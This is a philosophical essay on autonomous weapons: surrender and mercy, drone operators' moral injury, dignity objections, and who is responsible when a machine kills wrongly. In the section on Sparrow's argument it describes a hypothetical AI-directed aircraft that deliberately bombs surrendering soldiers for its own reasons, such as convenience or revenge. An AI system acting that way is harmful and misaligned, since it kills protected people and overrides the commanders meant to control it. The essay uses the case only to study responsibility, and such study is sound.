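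All these accounts come from one side, which wants Russians to surrender and has little reason to publish the attempts that failed. They show what an operator can do but are weak evidence of how often he does it. Other reports describe the opposite. *Russians used drone to eliminate their accomplice* carries a Ukrainian brigade's statement that Russians killed one of their own men with a drone as he ran to surrender. Aktuálně.cz's *Rusové zaútočili na vlastního vojáka. Chtěl se vzdát* describes a similar attack that wounded a man, and notes that nobody has independently verified it. If these reports are true, the Russian operators knew that the men were surrendering and attacked them for it.

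Software could recognise some surrenders. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) considered programs that detect a white flag, and a convention under which soldiers carry a "surrender beacon". He thought these would not solve the problem of the wounded, because an unconscious man may look to a sensor just like one lying in ambush. He doubted that a computer could make such distinctions without human-level intelligence. Programs that describe photographs and read handwriting have become common since he wrote. Such a program could probably read the cardboard sign today, though perhaps not on the small computer in a cheap drone.

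Besides recognising the man's gesture, the operators answered him, told him where to go and arranged for somebody to meet him. A one-way attack drone with no communications link could at best turn away, leaving him exposed to the next drone. An army can avoid much of the problem by limiting the target profile to objects such as aircraft or warships, which have distinctive shapes and few civilians around them. Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might be reliable in such settings, possibly more so than people, although the crew of a crippled ship can surrender too.

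An operator can also remain at the controls while contributing less judgment of his own. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models that gather and combine battlefield data. Suppose a drone's video shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy". The agent may decide which source to trust, send another sensor to look, and present the commander with a finished account. The commander still approves the strike, but he relies on an interpretation he did not make and may be unable to check. Davidovic concedes that outsiders don't know how far armies have gone in using such agents. Human interpretation doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In Kabul in 2021, Americans watched a car for hours before a drone strike on it killed ten civilians.

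### Mercy and refusal

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) discusses soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and found they did not want to shoot. In one example from the First World War, the poet Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath behind the lines. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

The bathing German whom Graves saw was a lawful target even undressed. Software looking for uniforms and rifles might well have passed over him, but only because he didn't match the profile. A programmer could add a rule that spares men who are bathing. That would be a policy rather than mercy, because somebody would have adopted it in advance for everyone, whereas Graves responded to one man he happened to see. The enemy would also soon learn to exploit the rule.

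Losing this response does not clearly wrong anybody. The bather had no right to mercy, and the sergeant broke no law by withholding it. But autonomous weapons would remove a chance of survival that depended on who held the rifle, and an unknown number of soldiers have lived because of that chance.

Operators can also use their discretion to be cruel. Russian drone operators in the Kherson region attacked civilians for months, and they could see whom they were attacking. The attacks killed more than 150 people, according to official sources cited in Lennon's UN News article, *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*. UN-appointed investigators concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity.

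Refusal can be a weak safeguard, as Kherson also shows, but it still has value. An army that wants to attack civilians with piloted drones needs a willing operator for each drone, and any operator may refuse, miss on purpose or tell a journalist. With autonomous weapons, the army needs people to write the target profile and crews to launch the drones. The crews could still refuse, but they may not know what the profile contains and so would have less reason to. Losing this safeguard seems more serious than losing the possibility of mercy, because the victims of an unlawful order have a right to have somebody refuse it.

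In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, tells a story that people often cite in favour of human control. In Afghanistan, a girl of about five or six walked around his hidden sniper team with some goats. The soldiers realised she was scouting for Taliban fighters, who arrived later. Nobody on the team considered shooting her, although Scharre believes the law of armed conflict would have allowed it because she was taking part in the hostilities. A robot that attacked every lawful target would therefore have killed her.

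Scharre's story is a weaker argument against software than it looks, because most armies would gladly accept a rule against attacking small children, and a program could follow it whenever it recognised a child. But the story does show that obeying the law is not enough, and that someone has to think of the exceptions beforehand. Scharre's team didn't need to foresee a five-year-old scout, because they knew what to do when they saw her. A programmer who hadn't thought of such a case would have left the girl's life to depend on the program's general rules.

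### The witness and what it costs him

The operator of a piloted drone usually sees whom he has attacked, at least until the video feed cuts out. After the reported ten-drone test near Chasiv Yar, the unit had to send other drones to find out what the first ones had done, and nobody would know if one of the dead soldiers had raised his hands to surrender.

The witness is lost because the drone has no radio link, not because software chooses the target. A reconnaissance drone can film an autonomous strike from above, and a missile flying to fixed coordinates may have no witness even though people chose its target. An army could therefore keep witnesses by giving up the radio silence that makes these drones attractive, but those witnesses would not be able to stop the attack.

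Watching can harm the person who does it by causing what psychologists call moral injury. According to a definition quoted in *Compromised Conscience*, a review of studies on emergency workers, this may follow from "perpetrating, failing to prevent, bearing witness to, or learning about" acts that violate one's deepest moral beliefs. Moral injury overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but guilt and shame are more central to it than fear.

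The evidence of PTSD among drone operators is weaker than the public discussion suggests. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, states that PTSD is at least as common among operators as among some combat troops. But the review cites a large study of US Army drone operators in which 8.2 percent developed PTSD within 24 months, compared with a typical 10 to 18 percent of deployed combat troops. Hernando Ortega found no operators who met the full diagnostic criteria.

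Xue and colleagues suggest three reasons for the low rate of diagnosed PTSD. Distance may protect operators. Operators may hide their symptoms because of stigma. Or the diagnosis may not fit them, since it normally requires exposure to a threat of death or serious injury, which operators far from the battlefield rarely face. The low rate is therefore poor evidence that moral injury is rare.

The comparison between roles is more informative. Operators who carry out strikes report more guilt, shame and brooding after missions than those who only watch, although the two groups may not differ in diagnosed PTSD. One would expect this difference if the decision to kill, and not just the sight of death, causes some of the harm. Xue and colleagues call part of this evidence preliminary. The American figures may also be a poor guide to Ukraine, where operators work within reach of enemy fire.

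Studies of soldiers suggest that few who go through a morally troubling event are lastingly injured by it. A meta-analysis, *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, estimates that 59 percent of armed forces personnel have been exposed to a potentially injurious event, with a wide margin of error (46 to 72 percent). In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, 504 people (26 percent of the sample) reported a morally challenging situation on deployment, but only eight of them scored high enough to indicate moral injury. Neither study was about drone operators, and many of the Swedes were distressed by things they had been forbidden to prevent rather than by killing.

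Sparing operators this burden is plainly good for them, but it is harder to establish whether it also removes a restraint. Moral injury comes too late to protect the victim of the attack that caused it, and could only restrain an operator who remembers the last strike or dreads the next. None of these studies measured whether distressed operators attack less often or more carefully, and exhaustion and numbness might just as well make them careless.

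An older worry does not depend on those data. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an essay on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, cites the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that modern people could be used "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could not see or imagine. Someone who launches ten drones into a wood and goes to lunch may feel fine, and that would have troubled Anders. His worry gives an army a reason to show launch crews what their weapons did, but not a reason to injure operators on purpose to keep them scrupulous.

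### The dignity argument

Many critics believe that being killed by software is an indignity in itself. The ICRC blog article *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) attributes this view to the philosopher Peter Asaro, Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns called the use of such systems an "affront to human dignity".

1. Nobody may deliberately kill a person without considering him as a person, whose life has value and who may have a claim to be spared.
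2. Software cannot consider anybody in this way. It compares sensor data with a target profile.
3. When software makes the kill decision, no human being considers the particular person it kills.
4. Using software to kill people therefore violates their dignity, even if they are lawful targets and a human operator would have killed the same ones.

The second step holds for the classifiers in current drones, but the first is less secure in war. Heyns was writing about law enforcement, where an officer may shoot someone only because of what that particular person is doing. Soldiers may shoot enemy soldiers, even sleeping ones, for being enemy soldiers, so it isn't obvious that they owe individual consideration to each one.

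Sparrow tries to fill this gap with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay on the morality of war. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be aimed at him "as a subject". On Sparrow's reading, a soldier who distinguishes combatants from civilians relates to the person in front of him as someone who might have a right not to be attacked. If a machine decides, Sparrow writes, then in some fundamental sense no one decides whether the target should live or die.

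The third step has drawn the most criticism, because older weapons don't recognise their victims either. Sparrow raises this objection himself. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away will almost never know whom it kills. When soldiers lay a mine, its victim isn't yet determined. If those soldiers can still respect their enemies as persons, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon presumably can too. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply that shares its title with Sparrow's paper and appeared in the same journal, calls the contrast between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

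One answer from defenders of the dignity argument is to accept the comparison and think worse of the older weapons. People are uneasy about mines, and many states have banned those that target people. But the main complaint is that mines maim civilians for decades, and a mine that killed only soldiers would have met much less opposition.

Another answer is that the missile is a tool, whereas the autonomous weapon comes between the commander and the victim. Sparrow points out that advocates undermine the comparison with mere tools whenever they praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions. This is a fair reply to the advocates, but it works less well against an image classifier trained on trucks, because its makers could describe fairly well what it will attack. At the other extreme, as Skerker, Purves and Jenkins stress in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*,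 a machine that became a full moral agent could recognise its victims as persons, and the objection would disappear. The argument therefore applies best to machines that are more sophisticated than today's cheap drones but short of full moral agency.

Skerker and colleagues offer their own version, based on a tacit contract between soldiers. Each soldier gives up his right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand what a human life is worth. A machine cannot understand this, so a commander cannot pass his permission to kill on to it. This explains why soldiers might accept being killed by a distant gunner but resent being killed by a robot. But a gunner doesn't pass his permission on to the shell, and Skerker and colleagues still have to show that a drone's software is more like a deputy than a shell. They also leave aside the more complex case of conscripts, who make up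 much of many armies and may not have agreed to anything.

Sparrow finally gives up the claim that the relationship is missing. He argues that respect depends partly on convention, as with the treatment of corpses. Mutilating a dead enemy causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime because of what it expresses. Sparrow reads an opinion survey as showing that most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. If they do, sending one is disrespectful for the same kind of reason. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics would like, though he thinks it is still enough to justify a treaty. Conventions can change once a weapon becomes familiar, and people who tell a survey they dislike armed robots may simply expect them to malfunction.

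Scharre defends the comparison with existing weapons by pointing out that artificial intelligence creates no fundamentally new way to die. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems* replies that moral agents owe each other respect whatever the outcome, so the manner of death is not the issue. That position is coherent, but the case of Graves's German shows that such respect may be worth little to the person who receives it. The sergeant saw a naked man, presumably knew he was a person, and shot him. If that killing satisfied Nagel's requirement, the victim gained nothing he could have noticed. A man trying to surrender would surely prefer a machine that reliably spared him to an operator who recognised his humanity and attacked anyway.

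The argument is also narrower than the campaign against autonomous weapons. It concerns software that selects people, and the software in Zaporizhzhia seems to have selected a propane tank. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* finds that critics have not agreed on a feature that is common to all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always a violation of dignity. Sharkey (2018), who is sympathetic to the critics, advises them not to rely on dignity alone.

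### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, who helped develop the contract argument, had earlier worked with Bradley Strawser on a different objection, which concerns the killer's motives rather than the victim's standing.

1. A soldier who kills should do so for the right reasons, for example because the target is a combatant and the attack serves a just cause.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires.
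3. Software has no such states.
4. An autonomous weapon therefore never kills for the right reasons, which counts against using it even if it attacks only lawful targets.

Skerker and colleagues trace the first premise to Augustine and Aquinas, who cared about a soldier's will as well as his conduct. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support it with an imagined recruit who hates the enemy's race and joins the army to kill its members, but obeys every rule and attacks only people a decent soldier would also have attacked. Most of us would still not want him in the army, so his reasons seem to matter apart from his results. They also compare the machine to an imagined sociopath who is indifferent to killing.

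The sociopath is the better comparison, but it also shows a weakness in the objection based on motives. As Skerker and colleagues acknowledge, a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. If most soldiers in some war kill out of hatred, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. It would also have been better if the operators who reportedly attacked their own surrendering comrades had lacked the motives that led them to do it.

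The third premise may not hold forever. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will make mistakes, and that useful ones would have to make moral distinctions and respond appropriately to human blame. A robot that did both might come closer to acting for reasons, but an object detector in a plywood drone does neither.

The more serious difficulty is again whether the software is the killer at all. Nobody objects that a bullet has no reasons, because the person who fired it has some. The commander who launches a drone might have reasons in the same way. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet or an ordinary mine, chooses whom to kill. They accept the odd consequence that a mine able to tell soldiers from children would be open to a moral objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine. They allow that the smarter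 mine could still be better overall, because other considerations can outweigh their objection. This makes their argument easier to believe, but it means the argument can't support an absolute ban. The argument is also separate from the question of who is to blame when the weapon kills the wrong person.

### The case for removing the operator

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to develop these weapons, apart from cost or military advantage, and that anyone who wants a ban has to show that the objections outweigh them.

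The best-known of these reasons is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that machines could one day obey the law of armed conflict more consistently than soldiers do. A robot is not afraid or angry. It can take greater risks to make sure of a target because its own survival matters less, and it may have better sensors and combine information faster. It also lacks the biases that lead people to see what they expect. Schieman notes that Arkin asks only that machines do better than soldiers do now, not that they be perfect.

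That standard may be lower than civilians would hope. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* summarises a US Army medical survey of troops in Iraq, which Arkin relies on, and calls its numbers staggering. Soldiers admitted to war crimes, had seen others go unreported, and often did not know what a war crime was. Given these findings, the claim that a robot could do better than the average soldier does not sound extravagant.

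Sparrow objects to using average human performance as the standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow holds that the proper standard for sparing civilians is perfection, even though people seldom reach it, and that only someone who cares about nothing but the death toll would accept a machine because it beats the average. He is right that a better average excuses no individual wrong. But an army still has to choose between weapons that will all sometimes kill civilians, and the number of deaths is a very good reason to prefer one. It would be difficult to explain to the families of the additional victims that they had to die so that a person could make the decision. Purves and Jenkins have argued that a much more accurate weapon could even be more respectful, since it would stop armies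 from attacking soldiers in ways that also kill their countrymen.

Arkin compares machines with frightened soldiers on the ground, but remote piloting has already removed much of that fear. An operator can also let his drone take risks to make sure of a target. An autonomous drone still has the advantage over a piloted one that it doesn't get angry, tired or bored. These differences matter, as Kherson suggests, but they are fewer than Arkin's list implies. His argument is also weaker because he was writing about future machines, not about the drones now flying in Ukraine.

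The other weak point is that whether a robot's attacks are lawful depends on the people who program it. Soldiers commit some crimes in rage, against their orders, and others because they were ordered to. Autonomous weapons could reduce the first kind, but they would not prevent the second, and they would remove the operators who might have refused. Such weapons might therefore improve the conduct of an army that respects the law while making it easier for one that deliberately attacks civilians to continue.

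In 2010 Strawser argued for remotely piloted aircraft on the grounds that they protect the attacker's own side. He defended a principle of unnecessary risk. Roughly, a commander who orders someone to pursue a good aim must choose a means that is just, does not make the world worse, and does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve the aim. The principle seems hard to reject in this case. If a drone can do the job as well as a pilot over enemy territory, sending the pilot endangers him unnecessarily.

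Strawser's principle can be extended to autonomous weapons, but it supports them less strongly because the operator has already left the aircraft. Operators in Ukraine still face some danger, which a drone that transmits nothing would reduce, but so might a fibre-optic cable or a better shelter. Moral injury could also count as a risk, though the principle concerns lethal risks. The principle also has conditions, and anyone who believes that autonomous killing wrongs its victims, or makes leaders readier to use force, will say that these weapons fail them because they are unjust or make the world worse. The principle cannot settle that disagreement. Strawser himself raises one such objection in his work with Purves and Jenkins.

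His principle is most persuasive for an interceptor that shoots down uncrewed attack drones, because the interceptor protects people and its target carries nobody who could surrender or deserve mercy. It is less persuasive for a drone that hunts infantry in a wood, because the operator it replaces was already fairly safe and was the only person who could have noticed a man with his hands up.

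## Whether anyone is responsible for a wrongful killing by the machine

Suppose a crew sends an autonomous drone to attack supply trucks on a road behind the front, and it destroys a bakery's delivery truck and kills the driver. If the drone had been piloted, an investigator would begin with the operator who picked out the truck and the commander who gave the order. But the crew of an autonomous drone can say that they never saw the truck, the commander that he never chose it, and the programmers that they had never heard of the road. If all these excuses are good, the driver's death falls into what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a harm is wrongful but we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for it.

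### Four meanings of "responsible"

Some of the disagreement about such gaps comes from the word itself, which people use for at least four different things.

The drone, the crew who launched it and the engineers who trained its classifier all caused the driver's death. In a weaker sense, so did the dispatcher who sent the driver down that road. Causing a death doesn't imply fault, since a falling tree can cause one too.

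Moral responsibility requires more. A person is morally responsible for the death if it is fair to expect him to answer for it, and to blame him if he has no good answer. With a good answer, he is responsible but not to blame. For example, a surgeon is responsible for an operation she chose to perform, but she is not to blame for the patient's death if the operation was worth the risk and she did it well.

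Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. It often comes with a position, so a defence minister may have to explain the driver's death to parliament, and even resign over it, although she had never heard of the drone.

Legal liability is responsibility that a court can enforce through punishment or compensation. A state can be liable even if nobody has identified a guilty individual. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* recounts that the claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines. Nobody was controlling the mines when they exploded, but the commission traced the fault to Eritrea's decision to lay them. A criminal conviction usually also requires proof of what a particular person intended or knew.

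Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) similarly distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is roughly the duty to look ahead and prevent harm. Closing one gap can leave another open. If the army compensates the driver's widow, for example, she may still not know why he died. The philosophical argument about autonomous weapons is mainly about moral responsibility.

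### Matthias on machines that learn

The general argument dates from 2004 and was not originally about weapons. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias argues that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. This is easy to apply to ordinary tools. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

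Occasionally nobody has control over an accident. If a technician on Earth is steering a rover on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole, we blame nobody and spread the cost over society. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases routine. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting so long that he misses his meeting. In another, a robot dog learns to gallop, which saves battery power, and runs into a child. In each case, the manufacturer can say that the machine had changed its own behaviour since it left the factory.

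Matthias points to two features of such machines that weaken control. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numbers, so engineers can test how it behaves but cannot tell from the numbers what it has learned. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors, so its designer must permit them.

Nothing published about the drones in Ukraine suggests that they learn in flight. Developers normally train recognition software like the Molniya's beforehand, and it does not change after the crew loads it. But Matthias's point about neural networks still applies, because developers can measure how often their classifier mistakes a bakery truck for an army truck but cannot predict which bakery truck it will misidentify.

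Much of the debate is about whether knowing the rate of error amounts to control. Matthias thinks it doesn't. He writes in a note that even if 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. Yet we hold people responsible for risks they know only in general. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, or whom, and we don't accept this as an excuse.

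### Sparrow's case against killer robots

Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up learning machines and would need new ways of assigning responsibility. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew the opposite conclusion for weapons. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft makes no targeting error and acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or that it wants revenge for robots the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

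1. A war can be just only if we can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, above all for the deaths of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army about the machine's limits, or if its choices went beyond what they could predict or control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose its own target, because his orders did not determine that choice.
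4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Typically, then, nobody is responsible for such killings, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow argues that respect for enemies requires someone to be responsible for killing them. Killing them without anyone accepting responsibility, he writes, treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the death and why. He adds a practical reason, that armies could not prosecute war crimes if nobody answered for them. He allows for accidents, but rules out a weapon if it is "typically impossible" to find someone responsible for the deaths it causes.

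He compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He also considers punishing the machine itself by docking its wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. None of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered, and suffered in a way that meant we would owe it something if we had punished the wrong one. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to its death would be no better than sending a human soldier.

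Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often assume. He says that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that it is somewhat unpredictable, using it is like firing long-range artillery. The commander accepts the risk of a stray shell when he gives the order, and he stays responsible. Sparrow put the autonomous weapons of 2007 in this class. The drones reported from Zaporizhzhia and Chasiv Yar seem to belong there too, because an image classifier has no aims of its own and does not decide against taking prisoners. To argue that nobody is responsible for a wrongful killing by today's drones, one has to claim that unpredictability alone excuses the commander. Matthias holds that position, but Sparrow rejected it for simple weapons.

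### The commander who knew the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, objects that the argument for a responsibility gap assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He thinks they do. The commander in the bakery case could have kept the drone on the ground, picked another road or waited until the civilian traffic had stopped. Wood (2024) makes the same point more bluntly, arguing that despite the hype about autonomy, some people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for what follows. Even Schieman, who sets out Sparrow's argument at length, grants that people who release lethal robots are, in an obvious sense, responsible for what the robots then do.

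Sparrow can reply that deciding whether a machine goes into battle is different from controlling what it does there. If a captain sends out a patrol and one of his soldiers shoots a prisoner against orders, we blame the soldier and not the captain, provided the captain trained and supervised his men properly. If a machine chose its own targets, the captain would be in the same position, but there would be nobody else to blame. Sparrow adds that it is odd to defend these weapons by comparing them with stray shells when they are promoted as smarter than shells.

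This reply works well for the machine in Sparrow's story but poorly for a classifier, which cannot disobey. Its mistakes come from its training, its threshold and where the crew sent it.

Sparrow compares the machine with a child soldier to show that it could fall between a tool and a soldier. Child soldiers make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, but they are too young to be held responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison proves the opposite. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda for decades, and nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the people those children killed. An adult who lets a learner drive alone is likewise responsible if the learner crashes.

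They are clearly right about Kony, but their comparison supports Sparrow more than they acknowledge. Kony is responsible for the killings because arming children is itself wrong, and the adult with the car keys is responsible because of negligence. If sending out a nearly autonomous robot is negligent in the same way, there is no responsibility gap, but using the robot is still impermissible, which is what Sparrow wanted to show. If sending it out is not negligent, the comparison no longer shows that the commander is responsible.

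### A tool or an agent

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that Sparrow's problem rests on a confusion. An autonomous weapon either is a moral agent or it isn't. If it is, it bears responsibility itself, in proportion to its autonomy. It would also have rights or interests, and reprogramming it or making it fight for us might be a serious wrong. If it is not an agent, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, morally the same as any other unforeseeable equipment failure.

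Robillard regards a weapon's software as a set of human decision procedures run on a computer. Clerks in a targeting office could apply the same rules by hand. If they ordered the shelling of a bakery truck because it met every criterion on their form, we would ask whether the people who wrote the form were responsible.

This seems right for today's drones, but it is too hasty as a general argument, because children are neither full agents nor tools. Simpson and Müller themselves describe the case of two ten-year-old boys in Britain who abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger, in 1993. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. Robillard might say that the boys were partly responsible, in proportion to their partial autonomy. But then no one bore the rest of the responsibility, which is the kind of gap he calls incoherent. Sparrow's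 argument requires only that a machine could one day be in the boys' position without a negligent adult behind it.

A reader who commented under Robillard's article raised a more practical difficulty. One group of people trains the weapon to recognise targets, another sets it to fire, and neither step alone would have killed anyone. With the work divided this way, it may be very hard to decide whom to hold responsible, and for how much. Even if someone is always responsible in principle, people may still be unable to find out who, and for the driver's widow that would be no different from nobody being responsible.

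Robillard also thinks that talk of a responsibility gap is harmful, because it lets designers and soldiers stop asking whether they were at fault. He gives no evidence that they react this way, but Peter Asaro has made a similar observation about commanders. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, Asaro said that as systems become less predictable, commanders feel less responsible for what the systems do.

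### Sharing the responsibility or volunteering for it

Perhaps the bakery driver's death resulted from several small failings: a contractor mislabelled some training pictures, the manufacturer tested the software mainly in summer, the ministry bought it in a hurry, and the battalion lowered the confidence threshold to get more hits. Each failing might be too minor to make anyone responsible for a death. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, therefore turns to group agency, the idea that an organised group can act and be responsible as a whole.

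An army is a good candidate for group responsibility because it has procedures for deciding, can learn from mistakes and can pay compensation. But Taylor's subtitle names the military-industrial complex, a loose network of forces, ministries and firms that never meets to decide anything. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have suggested that we may hold a group responsible before it is fully capable of responsibility, to push it to become capable, as parents do with children. That is a reason to treat the group as responsible from now on, but it does little for someone the machine has already killed. Sparrow could also object that when everyone in an organisation shares the responsibility, the victim's relatives still meet nobody who accepts it.

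Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that with sufficiently autonomous systems no single person can be accountable. They require a fair scheme of accountability to meet four conditions:

- nobody bears responsibility for an outcome without having contributed to it;
- nobody bears more than he could foresee;
- at least one party bears a share that is more than trivial;
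- the shares add up to the whole.

They measure a machine's autonomy, A, as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which are how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. When people and machines influence each other in a loop and A exceeds 1 − 1/n, the four conditions cannot all hold. Here n appears to be the number of members in the smallest such loop, which would make the threshold 0.5 for one operator and one machine.

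The threshold is consistent with a simple sum. If each of n members can foresee at most a share of 1 − A, their shares add up to at most n(1 − A). With two members and A = 0.72, the total is at most 0.56, so at least 0.44 of the responsibility is left over.

The proof doesn't settle the dispute between Sparrow and his critics, because it assumes that the shares of responsibility must add up to the whole. That condition is close to Sparrow's demand that someone answer for each death, so anyone who rejects the demand will also reject the condition. The theorem also applies only where there is a loop between people and machines. A drone with no link to anyone after launch is outside any such loop, so the result is more relevant to an operator supervising a swarm than to Zaporizhzhia.

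Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does, but they think a volunteer could fill the gap. A person of sufficiently high standing would accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The arrangement answers Sparrow's worry about fairness to the officer, since he agreed to it. The victim's relatives would also have someone to hold responsible. However, this looks more like accountability than moral responsibility. The volunteer can promise to explain a killing and to resign over it, but the promise doesn't make him the wrongdoer. A general might also volunteer readily if he expected never to face consequences.

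### Whether every death needs a culprit

Simpson and Müller mainly dispute the assumption that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. They compare weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires given the costs, the benefits and who bears the risk. They don't build it to survive everything, because the money would do more good elsewhere. Who is to blame for a collapse then depends on what went wrong.

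| What went wrong | Who is to blame for the bridge | Who is to blame for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody set or enforced a proper standard | Public authorities | Public authorities |
| The maker did not meet the standard | The engineer, and probably the inspector | The engineers |
| The user ignored the stated limits | The driver of a 7-ton truck on a 5-ton bridge | The commander who used it outside the permitted conditions |
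| Everyone did what morality required | Nobody, if a once-in-300-years flood brought it down | Nobody |

Their example for the last row is mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. Suppose it is acceptable for this to happen to one patient in 1,000. The company knows that some patients will suffer, so it is responsible and may owe them compensation. But it is not to blame if the drug was worth selling and the rate stays within that limit. Similarly, they argue, if a robot attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants and morality did not require it to be more reliable, nobody is necessarily to blame. They call this a blameworthiness gap and think it is acceptable.

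Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The robot must expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. The first condition addresses the complaint that an army protects its own soldiers at the expense of foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller imagine villagers in a valley that often floods. A dam above the village creates a new danger because it might burst, but if it makes the villagers less likely to drown overall, they have reason to accept it. If human troops would have killed 40 civilians and robots would kill 20, the civilians have a similar reason to accept the robots, even though the attacker's soldiers gain more by staying at home.

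The relatives in Sparrow's argument might find this a poor answer. An acceptable error rate explains why the army used the weapon but not why the weapon killed this driver. But the same is true of a stray shell, and Sparrow accepts artillery. His argument is stronger when it relies on the word "typically". He tolerates accidental deaths as regrettable failures, whereas a robot whose specification allows for some civilian deaths causes them in normal operation.

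In Simpson and Müller's example, the drug company is responsible for the hallucinations but not to blame for them. If whoever sets a robot's tolerance level is responsible in the same sense for the resulting deaths, then Sparrow has the responsible person he asked for. The remaining disagreement is over whether that person may decide that some number of wrongful deaths is acceptable, a decision armies already make about shells.

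Their defence also depends on measurements that nobody seems to have published for current drones. They thought it most promising in the air, under water and against armoured vehicles with distinctive shapes and heat patterns. Trucks are a harder case, and Ukraine's September 2026 test hardly measured whether drones can tell one truck from another. An army that doesn't know how often its drones attack civilians cannot show that they do so less often than its soldiers, so it cannot claim that everyone did what morality required.

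### The wish to punish someone

The driver's family may still want a trial even if there is a sound argument that nobody is to blame. Rao (2023), in a student essay for an Oxford ethics prize, writes that according to common-sense morality we owe it to the victims of an atrocity to punish the people who carried it out. The philosopher John Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for cases where a robot causes harm and people want to punish someone but find no fitting target. The company may owe money and the commander may owe an apology, but perhaps neither deserves prison, and the robot cannot deserve anything.

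Unlike a responsibility gap, a retribution gap depends on what people feel. It can arise even when someone is plainly responsible, if that person was careless but committed no crime. Danaher worried that people would then turn on scapegoats or lose confidence in the law.

He later argued that some gaps are worth tolerating. Certain choices are tragic because every option gives somebody a just complaint, and the person who has to choose may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose, and accepting that nobody is to blame, could spare people that burden. For example, an air-defence officer who has to choose which of two streets to bring an attack drone down over might be glad to leave the choice to a machine.

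The bakery truck case is different because the crew faced no dilemma. The army would have lost nothing by leaving the truck alone, and the driver died because of a mistake. Tolerating the responsibility gap would also relieve the commander but leave the driver's family without the person they could have asked for an explanation.

### When the blame lands on the operator

People who want someone to punish often find someone. Madeleine Elish, who researches automation and society, coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had real control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the person nearest the controls of an automated system takes the blame and so protects the technology and its designers.

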